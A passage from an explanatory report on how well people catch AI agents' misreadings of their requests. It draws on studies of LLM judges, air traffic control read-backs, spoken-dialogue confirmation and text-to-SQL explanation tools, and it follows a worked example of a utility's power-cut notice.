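O'Kane and colleagues suggest that omissions may be especially hard to spot in a drafted note, because the reader has to notice what is absent. The idea is plausible, and language models clearly have this difficulty. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took accurate notes, introduced one error into each, and asked language models to score both versions against the transcript. When the error was an added or altered fact, the models gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the judge's setup. When the error was a missing fact, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

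The evidence about people is weaker and points the other way. Fox and colleagues note that the doctors in Biro's simulation caught omissions about as often as factual errors. But there were only four errors, and the doctors missed most of them, so the comparison can't settle much. The dictation study allows another rough comparison. The signed version had 24% fewer missing words or phrases than the transcriptionists' version and 18% fewer wrongly added ones, so the doctors did no worse on omissions. But a missing word often leaves a broken sentence, whereas a missing fact or condition may leave one that reads well, as it did in the oxycodone order. The evidence seems to support saying that people often miss omissions, but not that they miss them more often than other errors.

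### Four conditions for a catch

Taken together, these studies suggest that a person will catch a misreading only under four conditions:

1. The misreading leaves a sign that the person could see.
2. The person knows the right answer.
3. The person can read what is on the screen.
4. The person looks at the relevant part.

Agents don't always give a visible sign that something has gone wrong. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people who had never used an agent try two commercial ones, Manus and OpenAI's Operator, on jobs such as planning a holiday or making slides. Fourteen ran into at least one operational error, for instance when a website blocked automated visitors. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many of its users didn't notice that anything had gone wrong. One said, "I didn't realize it was failing". Some blamed the website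 or their own computer.

Those errors were stalls, unrelated to how the agent had read the request. The same participant did notice a misreading when they asked for a slide deck about bats and received photographs with hardly any text. They complained that the agent had taken them for an expert. The study had told participants to make slides they would be willing to present, and this participant could not give a talk from those. The wrong assumption was visible in the slides, and the participant knew what they needed.

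People can miss an error even when it is prominently marked. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a row of question marks for the doctor to replace. Zhou and colleagues found 16 signed notes that still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. The doctors had dictated the notes themselves and would probably have recognized the marks, so most likely they had not looked. Some may also have forgotten what they said, since doctors took a median of almost a day to sign a note after it was returned.

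Whether a person knows the right answer is harder to judge, because a machine's suggestion can change what the person believes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating said to come from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which made the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced radiologists did best, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The review presents this as evidence of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking.

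A person checking how an agent interpreted their request has an advantage over a radiologist reading a mammogram. The mammogram can be ambiguous, but the manager knows that "Tuesday" meant tomorrow. This advantage covers only what the manager had in mind, not facts they never knew, such as which streets the Northside line feeds, or details they hadn't thought about before the agent filled them in. In those cases, the manager may well adopt the agent's confident suggestion as their own answer.

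Being able to read the code probably explains much of the effect of programming skill in *Looks Fine to Me*. Beginners and experts had the same written requirements, but experts could more easily see when a line of code contradicted them. One participant understood the expected output but not all of the code, so they accepted the code and ran the tests. Plain language can also be hard to follow when there is too much of it. Some of the people whom Shome and colleagues observed wanted to follow the agent's progress but found its logs hard to use because the important steps were buried in long, uniform text.

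Most misses in the programming experiment came from not looking at the relevant part. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what each participant did before handing in a function with a silent defect, and their counts allow the 43 misses to be sorted by where the check failed:

| What happened | Misses |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for instance by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" | 23 |
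| Tested a real risk, but a different one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect and did not manage to fix it | 4 |

In the 34 misses in the first three rows, the participant never had the revealing evidence in front of them. (It is a coincidence that there were also 34 highly confident misses.) In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did something beyond the compulsory check, but it would often have given the same result if the code had been right. Exposing the refund error, for example, required entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing whether the total came to zero. One participant noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether capital letters mattered, tested this, and found the defect.

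Better-targeted checking also seems to explain why the catch rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Participants did extra checking about as often in both rounds (92% of cases, then 91%), but the share of cases in which they recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. By the second round they had seen their first results, and some suspected a trap. Practice may also have contributed.

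Surveys suggest that clinicians normally check only part of what AI writes for them. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used AI to draft documents at least weekly. These users estimated that they checked 70% of the drafts line by line. Those who trusted the output more tended to check less of it, even though 64% of the whole group had met an error that could have affected a patient. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 41% of those using AI scribes said they corrected nearly all of their notes, while 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. Clinicians probably overstate how much they check, and the surveys can't show whether they read the lines that mattered.

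The four conditions account for 39 of the 43 misses in the programming experiment. The remaining four participants had a visible sign, understood it, knew it was wrong, and still handed in faulty code. So to catch a misreading, a person must be able to correct it as well as notice it. The conditions also don't explain why a person fails to look. One participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem worth much effort. Checking less carefully for that reason is reasonable if the person has judged the stakes correctly.

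### The power cut, condition by condition

Suppose the utility's agent shows the manager a draft text message with a "Send" button, and puts the recipient list and sending time behind a link marked "Details". The manager spends a few seconds reading the draft and presses the button. If the agent has understood everything, the draft is "Power will be off on Tuesday from 9 to 12." The table lists the predicted result of each misreading, but nobody has measured these cases.

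| Misreading | Does the draft look different? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Notice goes out at once, without waiting for the repair | No. Only the sending time differs. | Missed, unless the manager opens the details |
| The condition goes into the notice | Yes. It ends "unless tonight's repair works". | Uncertain |
| Wrong customers | No. Only the recipient list differs. | Missed, or caught if the number looks wrong |
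| Tuesday of next week | Only if the draft gives a date | Caught if it does |
| Nine in the evening until midnight | Only if the draft gives "a.m." or "p.m." | Caught if it does |
| Customers with medical equipment included | No. The recipient list lacks an exclusion. | Missed |

The manager could easily catch the wrong Tuesday or the wrong half of the day if the draft included the date and "a.m." or "p.m." The manager knows which day and time were meant and is already reading the draft, so those few extra characters would be enough to reveal the mistake.

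Sending the notice at once is a more dangerous error than it looks, because the wording is exactly what the manager wanted and even careful rereading would reveal no fault. The manager would catch the error by checking the sending time, but has no particular reason to check if the agent has always sent notices at the right time before.

Moving the condition into the notice changes the draft, so the manager could easily catch the misreading. But "unless tonight's repair works" is the manager's own phrase, and a hurried reader may take its repetition as proof that the model understood.

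Opening the details may not reveal that the wrong customers were selected. The manager had a description in mind, "everyone the line supplies", rather than a list of names, and so has nothing to compare with a list of 900 people from the wrong streets. If the details are a database query, the manager may not be able to read it. A total of 4,100 would suggest a mistake to anyone who knows that the line supplies about 900 customers, and an engineer with a map of the network could check the streets.

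The error about customers with medical equipment is the hardest to catch, since nothing in today's request mentions last week's rule against texting them. The manager would have to remember the rule, open the details and look for something absent. Fox and colleagues improved machine judges' detection of missing facts by first listing every fact in the transcript and then checking the note for each one. Two versions of this method flagged 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions, with false alarms on 3% and 6% of complete notes. Those detection rates are still low, but a manager could use the same method with a list of standing instructions. Checking whether each instruction appears in the agent's plan is easier than asking whether anything is missing.

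The result would change again if a colleague approved the draft instead of the manager. The colleague may know the network better and spot the wrong streets at once. But if the draft gives the date as Tuesday of next week and the manager meant tomorrow, the colleague has no way of knowing that the date is wrong, however clearly it is displayed.

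## What does air traffic control show about repeating instructions back?

An air traffic controller checks how a pilot understood an instruction that the controller gave a few seconds earlier. That is closer to the utility manager's position than the studies above, in which programmers and doctors checked work against a brief or message that someone else had written. Researchers have also used recordings of real flights to count the errors in thousands of these exchanges.

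### From instruction to correction

The controller radios an instruction to an aircraft, addressing it by its call sign (usually an airline name and flight number). The pilot repeats the instruction and adds the call sign. The controller compares the repetition with the original instruction and corrects the pilot if the two differ.

ICAO's *Air Traffic Management* (2016), a manual of procedures from the United Nations' aviation agency, makes both the listening and the correction a duty. Pilots must always read back the following:

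- the route
- permission to enter, land on, take off from, cross or taxi along a runway, and orders to stop short of one
- the runway in use, the air pressure setting for the altimeter, the code that identifies the aircraft on radar, and any instruction about altitude, heading or speed

For other instructions, including conditional ones, a pilot may instead give an acknowledgement that makes clear they have understood and will comply. American rules are looser for pilots. AVweb's *Misheard Mistakes* points out that under these rules pilots "should" read instructions back, but controllers must make sure any read-back is correct.

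Cardosi (1993), in *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, describes a read-back error that the controller missed. The controller told a pilot to descend to "one two thousand", or 12,000 feet. The pilot replied "out of two zero zero for two thousand", which means leaving 20,000 feet for 2,000. The controller should have repeated the 12,000 and listened for a second read-back, but went on to give the local air pressure. The pilot may only have misspoken, but a pilot who had heard 2,000 would have taken the controller's reply as a sign that the read-back was correct.

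ICAO also tells controllers to use standard phrasing for instructions as far as practicable. An incident in Cardosi, Falzarano and Han (1998), *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors*, shows why. A controller told a pilot to turn left to a heading of 270 degrees, and the pilot answered, "OK, leaving 310 for 270". The controller thought the pilot was turning from heading 310 to heading 270. The pilot meant a descent from 31,000 feet to 27,000, and the aircraft came closer to other traffic than the rules allowed. The pilot had repeated the right number but left out the word "heading". Cardosi and colleagues therefore recommend that pilots always say whether a number is a heading, an altitude or a speed.

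### How often controllers miss an error

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) paid for a series of studies of recorded radio traffic. Cardosi's 1993 study covered "en route" traffic (flights between airports). *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) covered control towers, and *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) covered aircraft approaching and leaving airports. These three studies each used about 48 hours of recordings. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) examined ten more hours of en route traffic.

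| Recordings | Instructions | Wrong read-backs | Errors the controller did not correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| En route, 1993 | 3,576 | 27 (0.8%) | 3 (11%) |
| Tower, 1994 | 8,444 | 19 (0.2%) | 7 (37%) |
| Approach and departure, 1996 | 9,409 | 81 (0.9%) | 32 (40%) |
| En route, 2017 | 1,169 | 9 (0.8%) | 2 (22%) |

Across the four studies, controllers corrected 92 of 136 read-back errors (68%), though most of the errors come from a single study. Cardosi and colleagues' 1998 report cites another study, of ground traffic at airports, in which controllers corrected only half. Wrong read-backs are rare as a share of instructions, but they happen almost once an hour on each radio frequency, according to the same report.

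Controllers caught 68% of the errors, well above the 39% of silent defects that programmers fixed in *Looks Fine to Me*. This is expected because the controller can hear the error, has just spoken the right answer, and understands the language in which the pilot replies. Those facts meet the first three conditions for catching a misreading, and the only one left is that the controller pays attention to the relevant words. Even so, these trained professionals missed about a third of the errors.

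Some misunderstandings also don't show up in the recordings. Pilots talking to the tower read back only 28% of messages in full and 37% in part. They answered most of the rest with "roger" or something similar, or just a click of the microphone, which wouldn't reveal a misheard instruction. Even a correct read-back doesn't guarantee a correct action. One pilot in the 1996 recordings repeated a radio frequency correctly, dialled it wrongly, and had to call back to ask for it again.

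### Why errors slip through

For their 1998 report, Cardosi and colleagues analysed 386 accounts of misunderstandings that pilots and controllers voluntarily submitted to a US safety database. The most common contributing factors were similar call signs on the same frequency (15% of reports), pilots hearing what they expected to hear (13%) and a busy controller (11%). People mostly report errors that had consequences, so these percentages don't show how common each factor is in ordinary traffic.

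Expectations can affect what both pilots and controllers hear. In one report, a controller had told a crew to expect the right-hand of two parallel runways, and the next controller apparently cleared them for the left. Everyone in the cockpit was wearing a headset and heard "right". The captain read back the wrong runway, and the tower then cleared them to land on it. Controllers hear a correct read-back more than 99% of the time, so they come to expect one.

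Familiar values may be easier to check. In the 1996 recordings, controllers missed 3 of 14 altitude errors but 16 of 29 heading errors. Cardosi and colleagues suggest that controllers may catch more altitude errors because they routinely assign the same altitudes. A wrong altitude would then stand out, whereas almost any heading sounds plausible. Similarly, the utility manager would notice if the recipient list had 4,100 people on it, but not if it had the wrong 900.

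Controllers can miss read-back errors when they are busy, because they listen to one pilot while planning what to say to the next. One controller missed an error while briefing a replacement and taking a message from a supervisor. In 2009 a small aeroplane and a helicopter collided over the Hudson River, killing nine people. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, US investigators listed a controller's personal telephone call among several probable causes. The call had distracted the controller from duties that included correcting the aeroplane pilot's read-back of a radio frequency.

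Long instructions can also cause errors. In the 1996 study, read-backs of instructions with four or more pieces of information made up 26% of all read-backs but contained 51% of the errors. The tower recordings show little of this effect, perhaps because pilots near an airport can predict much of what a long message will contain. Speaking speed had a clearer effect in a laboratory experiment described in the 1998 report. When the same controller spoke at 210 words a minute instead of 156, the share of instructions that led to a wrong read-back or a request to repeat rose from 5% to 12%.

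Sometimes a pilot correctly reads back an instruction that was itself wrong. One controller meant to assign a heading of 050 degrees but said 200. Such cases made up 18% of the errors in the 1998 report. The read-back gives the controller a chance to notice the mistake only if they compare it with their plan, not just with what they remember saying. Cardosi and colleagues recommend checking the read-back against the written notes for the flight.

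Missed read-backs remain a concern. *Importance of ATC Readback and Hearback* (2025), a paper Pakistan presented to an ICAO meeting, lists many of the same causes and includes a checklist for spot checks of controllers.

### Programs that listen for errors

Software could check read-backs alongside the controller. The German Aerospace Center, DLR (2023), tested a detector that extracts the call sign, the type of command and its value from the controller's instruction and the pilot's read-back, then compares them. In one example, a controller assigns the radar code 2762 and the pilot reads back 2761. On a test set of 87 wrong read-backs and about 2,200 correct ones, the detector found 71 of the errors (82%) but also raised 145 false alarms. DLR puts the human detection rate at 40% to 60%, which is lower than most of the FAA studies found.

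Two thirds of the detector's alarms were false, and the proportion would probably be higher in daily use. Errors made up nearly 4% of the test set but under 1% of instructions in the FAA recordings. At an error rate of 0.8%, the detector would raise about ten false alarms for every real error it found, and controllers might soon learn to ignore it.

Language models may help distinguish read-back errors from harmless differences in wording. *SCOPE* (2026) describes two cases in which a language model corrects another component of an error detector. That component had accepted a read-back that changed heading 330 to 30 and flight 118 to 1118, and had rejected another that differed only in phrasing. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026), models label each read-back with a type of error and a level of risk, so a pilot's "ehm" doesn't count against a correct repetition.

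In the second case in *SCOPE*, the controller gave a conditional instruction, "when established on the localizer, descend on the glide path". The localizer is a radio beam that marks the line of the runway, and the glide path is the slope down to it. The pilot read back "established on the localizer and glide path", omitting "when" and "descend". This still counts as a correct readback, presumably because pilots already know the order of the steps. The manager's agent has no such procedure to rely on, so a summary that omitted "unless" could change what it did.

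### How well models read controllers' instructions

A program can't check a read-back reliably unless it understands the instruction. In *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (2026), Chang, Guleria and colleagues tested eleven models on 1,000 radio messages from Singapore's Changi Airport, mostly between ground controllers and pilots. Given the text of one message at a time, each model had to identify the type of action, such as "hold" or "taxi", and details such as the call sign and runway.

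Standard scores treat every detail alike, so a missed greeting costs as much as a missed runway. Chang and colleagues asked five tower controllers in Beijing to rate how much each kind of detail matters for safety, and turned the average ratings into weights. Call signs received 1.00, runways and conditions 0.95, taxiways 0.90, radio frequencies 0.30 and greetings 0.05. The risk score for a message is:

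> score = action factor × (total weight of the critical details the model got right ÷ total weight of all the critical details)

The action factor is 1 if the model identifies the action correctly. Otherwise, it is 0 for a high-risk action such as "hold", 0.4 for a medium-risk one and 0.8 for a low-risk one. For example, an instruction to contact another controller is medium-risk and has three critical details: the call sign (1.00), the frequency (0.30) and the name of the controller's position (0.25). A model that gets only the frequency wrong scores 1.25 ÷ 1.55, or 0.81. A model that gets only the call sign wrong scores 0.35, or 0.14 if it also gets the action wrong.

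A preview version of Gemini 3 Flash had the best average risk score, 0.69, and scored 0.82 on a standard measure of picking out details. A stricter rule scored a message zero for any error in the action or a critical detail. Under that rule, GPT-5.1 did best with 0.42, and no other model exceeded 0.27.

Chang and colleagues conclude that errors concentrate in details with serious consequences. The leading models often got more than 94% of call signs right, while several weaker ones got fewer than one in five runways right. The conclusion fits the best models less well, since weighting the details by importance raised GPT-5.1's score from 0.75 to 0.88, and it fell to 0.68 only when the penalty for mistaking the action was added. The runway figures also rest on only 68 of the 4,779 labelled details.

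The newest of the eleven models date from late 2025, and none were trained for this task, so later or specially trained models would probably do better. The test also left out the earlier messages, which a controller or pilot would have heard. Another test, using speech, produced risk scores of 0.07 or less, but it combined general-purpose speech recognition with GPT-4o-mini, one of the weaker models. Specialised speech recognition can be much more accurate. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research database, the project behind DLR's detector got fewer than 3% of controllers' words wrong.

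### Should anyone command a machine in ordinary language?

In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army, Freestone argues against using ordinary language to command machines when the stakes are high. Language evolved among people who partly cooperate and partly compete, and they use it mostly to gossip, persuade and entertain. Words have several meanings, and speakers leave much unsaid because listeners can fill it in from context. In a programming language, each symbol has one meaning and the programmer must spell everything out.

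Armies command people in ordinary language, but they restrict it with standard vocabulary, fixed formats for orders, call signs and read-backs. Freestone argues that these measures reduce ambiguity without removing it, so even an AI system that understood orders as reliably as trained soldiers do would be unsuited to high-stakes tasks. Freestone accepts language models for low-stakes work such as summarising and translating, but recommends against them for tasks that require a high level of trust or autonomous decisions.

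Air traffic control suggests that ambiguity is tolerable if enough of the resulting errors are caught in time. Controllers direct aircraft in a restricted form of ordinary language, with lives at stake, and when pilots repeat instructions back, they do so correctly about 99% of the time. Programming languages don't prevent misunderstandings either, because a person can translate an intention into the wrong command. In Brennan's example, Don lost his report by entering two valid commands.

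Freestone also points out that attempts since the 1960s to program computers in ordinary language failed. That argument is much weaker now, since the developers whom Tang and colleagues studied program this way every day. But misread intent was those developers' second most common complaint, which supports Freestone's worry about ambiguity. The reply to Freestone also depends on how well the check works, and aviation's check relies on trained people and shared conventions. Freestone's argument seems a better reason to restrict wording and build in checks than to rule out ordinary language.

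### What carries over to software

Controllers can send some instructions to the cockpit as text over a data link, and ICAO's rules don't require pilots to read these back aloud unless the local authority decides otherwise. Lennertz and colleagues explain that text removes errors caused by accents or fast speech, and lets the pilot reread the message. But a controller can still send the wrong instruction, and a pilot can still misread it. The manager's typed request has the same strengths and weaknesses, which is why a word-for-word echo from an agent adds little, though it might help a manager who typed "Tuesday" and meant Wednesday.

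A fixed list of items to confirm would be more useful. ICAO chose its list for safety, and a utility could make its own for outage notices, covering the recipients, date, hours, sending time and any conditions. ICAO lets pilots simply acknowledge conditional instructions, but the utility should require agents to repeat any conditions, because agents sometimes drop them.

Controllers can also catch a misunderstanding later by watching where the aircraft goes. SKYbrary's *Read-back or Hear-back* notes that a controller who misses an error may discover it when the display shows the aircraft straying. By then the aircraft may already be too close to another, but there may still be time to turn it. The manager has no time to intervene once the text messages have gone out.

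The read-back works as well as it does because controllers and pilots train for it and share a small vocabulary. If both know exactly what "hold short" means, repeating the words is good evidence of understanding. But the 1996 study cites earlier research in which pilots and controllers understood "established on the localizer" differently. Pilots considered themselves established as soon as their instruments picked up the beam, while controllers meant that the aircraft was flying steadily along it. A pilot could repeat the phrase word for word and still turn or descend too early.

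A manager and an agent have no shared manual, so many more of their phrases, such as "customers on the Northside line", could mean different things to each of them. The agent would have to put such a phrase in other words to reveal the difference.

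## Does it help when the system restates the request in plain language?

A system can restate a request by paraphrasing what the user typed or by describing the command it is about to run. Both produce a sentence or two of plain English, but only the description of the command shows how the system interpreted the request.

Suppose the agent has made three of the mistakes from the power-cut example at once. It has dropped the condition about the repair, picked Tuesday of next week, and taken "Northside" to mean a postal district. A paraphrase of the manager's words might be:

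> I'll tell customers on the Northside line that their power will be off on Tuesday between 9 and 12, unless tonight's repair succeeds.

The manager would agree with every word. The paraphrase repeats "Northside line", "Tuesday" and "9 and 12", and the manager supplies the right meaning for each phrase without noticing. It even includes the condition, which the agent is about to ignore. A description of the command would be harder to approve:

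> Send now (Monday 2 March, 4.10 p.m.) to 4,100 customers whose postal district is Northside: "Power will be off on Tuesday 10 March from 9 a.m. to noon."

The command is more specific than the request because software needs exact values. The agent can't look up "customers on the Northside line" without choosing a field in the customer database, and it can't send a message without choosing a time. If the utility's notices carry a date, the agent also has to choose a specific Tuesday. The description shows the manager these choices, so the manager can compare them with what the request was supposed to mean.

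A description of the command is less good at revealing omissions. The one above doesn't mention the repair because the command doesn't, so the manager has to notice the gap or infer it from "Send now". A fixed list of items to confirm, like the one pilots use, would help if it included exclusions and left no line blank. The manager could then see that "Conditions: none" is wrong, and one who remembers last week's rule about customers with medical equipment could see that "Exclusions: none" is wrong too.

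The description must also match the command the agent finally runs. If the agent revises the command after the manager has agreed to it, the manager hasn't checked the version that runs.

### Explicit and implicit confirmation

Designers of telephone services faced this problem long before language models, because speech recognition made many mistakes. Before using the details of a request, their systems repeated them to the caller in one of two ways. *Explicit confirmation* is a question asked only to check those details. *Implicit confirmation* includes the details in the next question, so the conversation moves on unless the caller objects.

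Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues (2001), in *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction*, studied 120 calls that 20 people made to two Dutch train timetable services. One caller wanted to go from Eindhoven to Reuver. The system replied with an implicit confirmation, "On what day do you want to travel from Eindhoven to Winsum?" Later in the call it used an explicit one, "So you want to travel from Eindhoven to Zutphen today at 20.00?" A caller can reject the explicit question with a simple "no". The implicit one takes more work to answer because the caller has to reject the assumed station as well as name a day.

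In the recordings, callers used more words to reply when a confirmation was wrong. Their replies to implicit confirmations averaged 7.1 words when the confirmation was wrong and 3.2 when it was right. For explicit confirmations, the averages were 3.4 and 1.7. Callers said nothing after about 10% of the wrong implicit confirmations and 3% of the wrong explicit ones. They reacted in much the same way whether the system had misheard them or had wrongly assumed something, such as that they wanted to travel today.

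Callers corrected the system in 24 of their 26 spoken replies to wrong implicit confirmations (92.3%), and met another three with silence. These figures don't establish a high catch rate, because the sample is small and Krahmer and colleagues had already excluded 44 exchanges, including those in which the caller accepted a wrong result by accident or on purpose. The 44 also include interruptions and unrelated questions, so the number of accepted errors is unclear. If ten of the 44 were wrong implicit confirmations that callers accepted, the share corrected would fall to about 60%.

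According to *Analysis of user behavior under error conditions in spoken dialogs*, callers who discovered an error through an implicit confirmation were less likely to get the conversation back on track, and took longer to do so, than those who discovered it in other ways, such as being asked to repeat themselves. Explicit confirmation can also fail, because people don't always give a plain yes or no. In the Dutch calls, about 6% of replies to a wrong explicit confirmation contained a "yes", perhaps because the caller was accepting the correct part before changing the rest. A system that checked only for "yes" would have carried on with the error.

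*Requesting confirmation*, a guide for designers from the speech software company Nuance, warns that people may not notice when an implicit confirmation is wrong, or may be reluctant to correct it. It recommends explicit confirmation when the system is unsure what it heard or is about to do something it can't undo.

Agents also confirm details implicitly. Suppose an agent has the wrong date for a notice and asks, "Should the notice for Tuesday 10 March include the helpline number?" A manager who is thinking about the helpline may just answer "yes" without noticing the date. Since nobody can unsend the notice, an agent following Nuance's advice would ask about the date separately.

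### Checking a database query

Database questions are a good test of restatements, because the command is a short piece of text and researchers can work out the right answer in advance. Most business databases use SQL, a language for retrieving and changing records. To find the recipients of the notice, the utility's agent might write:

`SELECT phone FROM customers WHERE district = 'Northside'`

This query fetches the phone number of every customer whose district is Northside. A manager who has never seen SQL could probably guess that, but many queries combine several tables and are far harder to follow.

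In *Semantic Decomposition of Question and SQL for Text-to-SQL Parsing*, Eyal, Bachar and colleagues (2023) tested whether people check a query better when they see it as a series of steps. One of their examples is a question about the official language of the country whose head of state is Beatrix. The steps find that country, list the languages of every country, keep the official ones, and match the two results by country code.

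Four software engineers, each with over five years' experience but no special expertise in SQL, judged whether 22 difficult queries matched the questions they were meant to answer. Half the queries were wrong. Each engineer saw 11 of the 22 queries as steps and the other 11 as SQL.

| | Steps | SQL |
|---|---|---|
| All queries judged correctly | 67% | 34% |
| Wrong queries recognised as wrong | 53% | 50% |
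| Correct queries recognised as correct | 79% | 25% |

The steps seem to have nearly doubled the engineers' overall accuracy, almost entirely by reducing false rejections from 75% to 21%. That reduction is useful because people may stop using a tool if they keep rejecting its correct work. But the share of wrong queries the engineers caught hardly changed, and they missed nearly half in either form.

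Each percentage for wrong or correct queries is based on only about 20 judgements. The SQL results are also strange, because the engineers rejected correct queries more often than wrong ones and did worse than chance. The engineers saw the steps in a formal notation, and Eyal and colleagues built a separate tool to translate it into English. The experiment is therefore better evidence for breaking a query into parts than for restating it in plain language.

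### What people do with an explanation

Plain-language steps were among the aids in a larger experiment that Ning, Tian and colleagues describe in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2023). They gave 26 people queries that language-processing models had got wrong and asked them to fix as many as they could in 45 minutes. For each query, participants either edited the SQL directly or had one of three aids:

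- an explanation in plain-language steps, with sample results for each step and drop-down menus for replacing a wrong name or value
- a diagram of the query
- a chatbot that asked about parts of the query and then changed it

None of the aids made a clear difference to how many queries participants fixed or to the average time they took. Participants fixed 55% of the queries by direct editing, 56% with the explanation, 60% with the diagram and 53% with the chatbot, differences well within what chance would produce.

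Expertise affected which aids people chose to use. The table gives the share of queries on which participants used an aid when they had it.

| Participants | Explanation in steps | Diagram | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 86% | 88% | 38% |
| Intermediate | 84% | 90% | 44% |
| Experts | 53% | 43% | 41% |

Half of the 26 participants ranked the explanation as the most useful method and none ranked it last, while 16 ranked the chatbot last. When one person asked the chatbot to change a column in one part of a query, it also changed a column in another part. One expert considered the steps redundant because most errors were obvious at first glance.

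Most participants said the explanation helped them find an error, but half said it didn't help them fix one. The drop-down menus could replace a wrong item but couldn't add a missing step, so people who understood the error still had to fix the SQL by hand.

The experiment provides limited evidence about catching misreadings, for two reasons. Every query was wrong, so participants never had to decide whether there was an error to find. Ning and colleagues also counted a task as direct editing when the participant ignored an aid. Experts ignored the step-by-step explanation and the diagram more often than others, so this probably moved some of their tasks into the direct-editing group and may have hidden a benefit of these aids.

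### Explanations that people can test and edit

*SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that lets people correct the explanation itself. In an invented example, a social scientist named Alice asks which airport had the most flights to the most popular destination in the first quarter of 2022. The tool writes a query and explains it in numbered steps, one of which is "Keep the records where month is January." The tool has misread the first quarter as January, and no step mentions the year. Alice changes the step to cover January to March, adds another for 2022, and asks for a new query.

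She can also click a step to see the records that remain after it, or point at a column's name to see the column. Tian and colleagues added these features after three people tried an earlier version and struggled to understand some operations from the words alone. "Merge data in table flight and table travel" is accurate, but it means little to someone who has never merged two tables.

Thirty people compared SQLucid with versions of the chatbot and the step-by-step tool from the experiment by Ning and colleagues. Half had never used SQL. They had ten minutes to work on eight questions with each tool.

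| Tool | Questions finished | Share of finished answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.0 | 56% |
| Steps with drop-down menus | 5.4 | 67% |
| SQLucid | 6.6 | 85% |

People who had never used SQL got an average of 5.4 questions right with SQLucid, close to the experts' 5.9. The tool's first query was correct for only about half of the questions, so users must have noticed and fixed many errors. If they seldom broke a correct query, a rough calculation from the averages suggests that they caught around two thirds of the incorrect ones.

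Both SQLucid and the tool with drop-down menus explain the query in steps, so plain language alone can't account for the gap between them. SQLucid shows results from the whole database, while the older tool used a small sample that could mislead people. SQLucid also accepts corrections in free text. Tian and colleagues tested their own design against their reconstructions of other people's designs, so the size of the advantage needs independent confirmation.

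These studies also used old models. Current models write much better SQL, so people would now encounter fewer errors, though the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

### Plausible answers to the wrong question

A later study shows what people can miss when they see the SQL without a plain-language explanation. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave 12 questions to each of 20 people who knew SQL. Ten used a commercial tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which wrote queries that they could read, edit and run. The other ten wrote their own queries.

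Participants who used the tool took 31% less time per question but got 46% right, compared with 64% for those who wrote SQL by hand. With so few people, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Part of the difference came from one participant, for whom the tool timed out on 11 of the 12 questions. Without that person, the scores were 50% and 64%.

People using the tool submitted 65 wrong answers, and 34 of these came from queries that ran normally and returned a believable result. One question asked how many authors were named Adam. Four of the ten people submitted a query that searched for "Adam" anywhere in a name, so it also counted authors such as Abigail Adams and Douglas Adams. It returned 39, which was plausible, but the right answer was 21.

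A restatement might not have been enough here. "Count the authors whose name contains 'Adam'" describes the query accurately, but a hurried reader could easily take "contains" to mean "is". A list of the 39 names would have made the mistake much easier to see. The manager at the utility might also overlook the phrase "whose postal district is Northside" but notice a street on the list that belongs to another line.

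The share of errors that users caught in this study is unknown, because the tool didn't keep the model's first version of each query. Ipeirotis and Zheng could count the errors that users submitted but not the ones that users had already found and fixed. Recordings of four users suggest that confidence was a poor guide to correctness here too. They said something positive on 23 questions, and 10 of those ended in a wrong answer.

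### Translating the query back

Another way to restate a command is *back-translation*, in which a program turns the command into a request again and compares it with the original. Sun, Cai and Kok (2025), in *Talk Less, Verify More*, automated the whole process for database queries:

1. One model writes a query to answer a question.
2. A second model receives the query and a description of the database, but not the question, and writes the question that the query would answer.
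3. The second model then sees both questions and judges whether they have the same meaning.
4. The first model uses the best-scoring queries as the starting point for another attempt, for up to ten rounds.

Hiding the original question in the second step matters because a model that could see it might repeat it, and the two questions would then match even if the query was wrong.

Back-translation produced small gains. It raised the share of correct queries from 44.3% to 46.0% on one standard set of database questions, and from 10.3% to 12.3% on a harder set. The comparison system already used a model to score each query, so these are gains over another automatic check. When Sun and colleagues tried the method on mathematical word problems, for which the first model wrote short programs, accuracy fell from 29% to 22%. They suggest that the original and back-translated problems can match in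 overall meaning even when the program gets a step wrong.

In a separate test of comparing questions, the second model judged 93.5% of pairs correctly, including pairs that differed only in details such as "ascending" and "descending". Sun and colleagues therefore attribute most of the remaining weakness to the translation back into a question. They used CodeLlama-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, which are both several years old, and newer models would probably translate more accurately.

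Better translation wouldn't remove every misreading, because the comparing program has only the words of the request. If the manager wrote "Tuesday" and the back-translation includes "Tuesday 10 March", the program may well accept the match, but a manager who meant a different Tuesday would reject it at once. The manager could also read the back-translation, although Sun and colleagues want to spare people the work of checking and included no human users in their tests.

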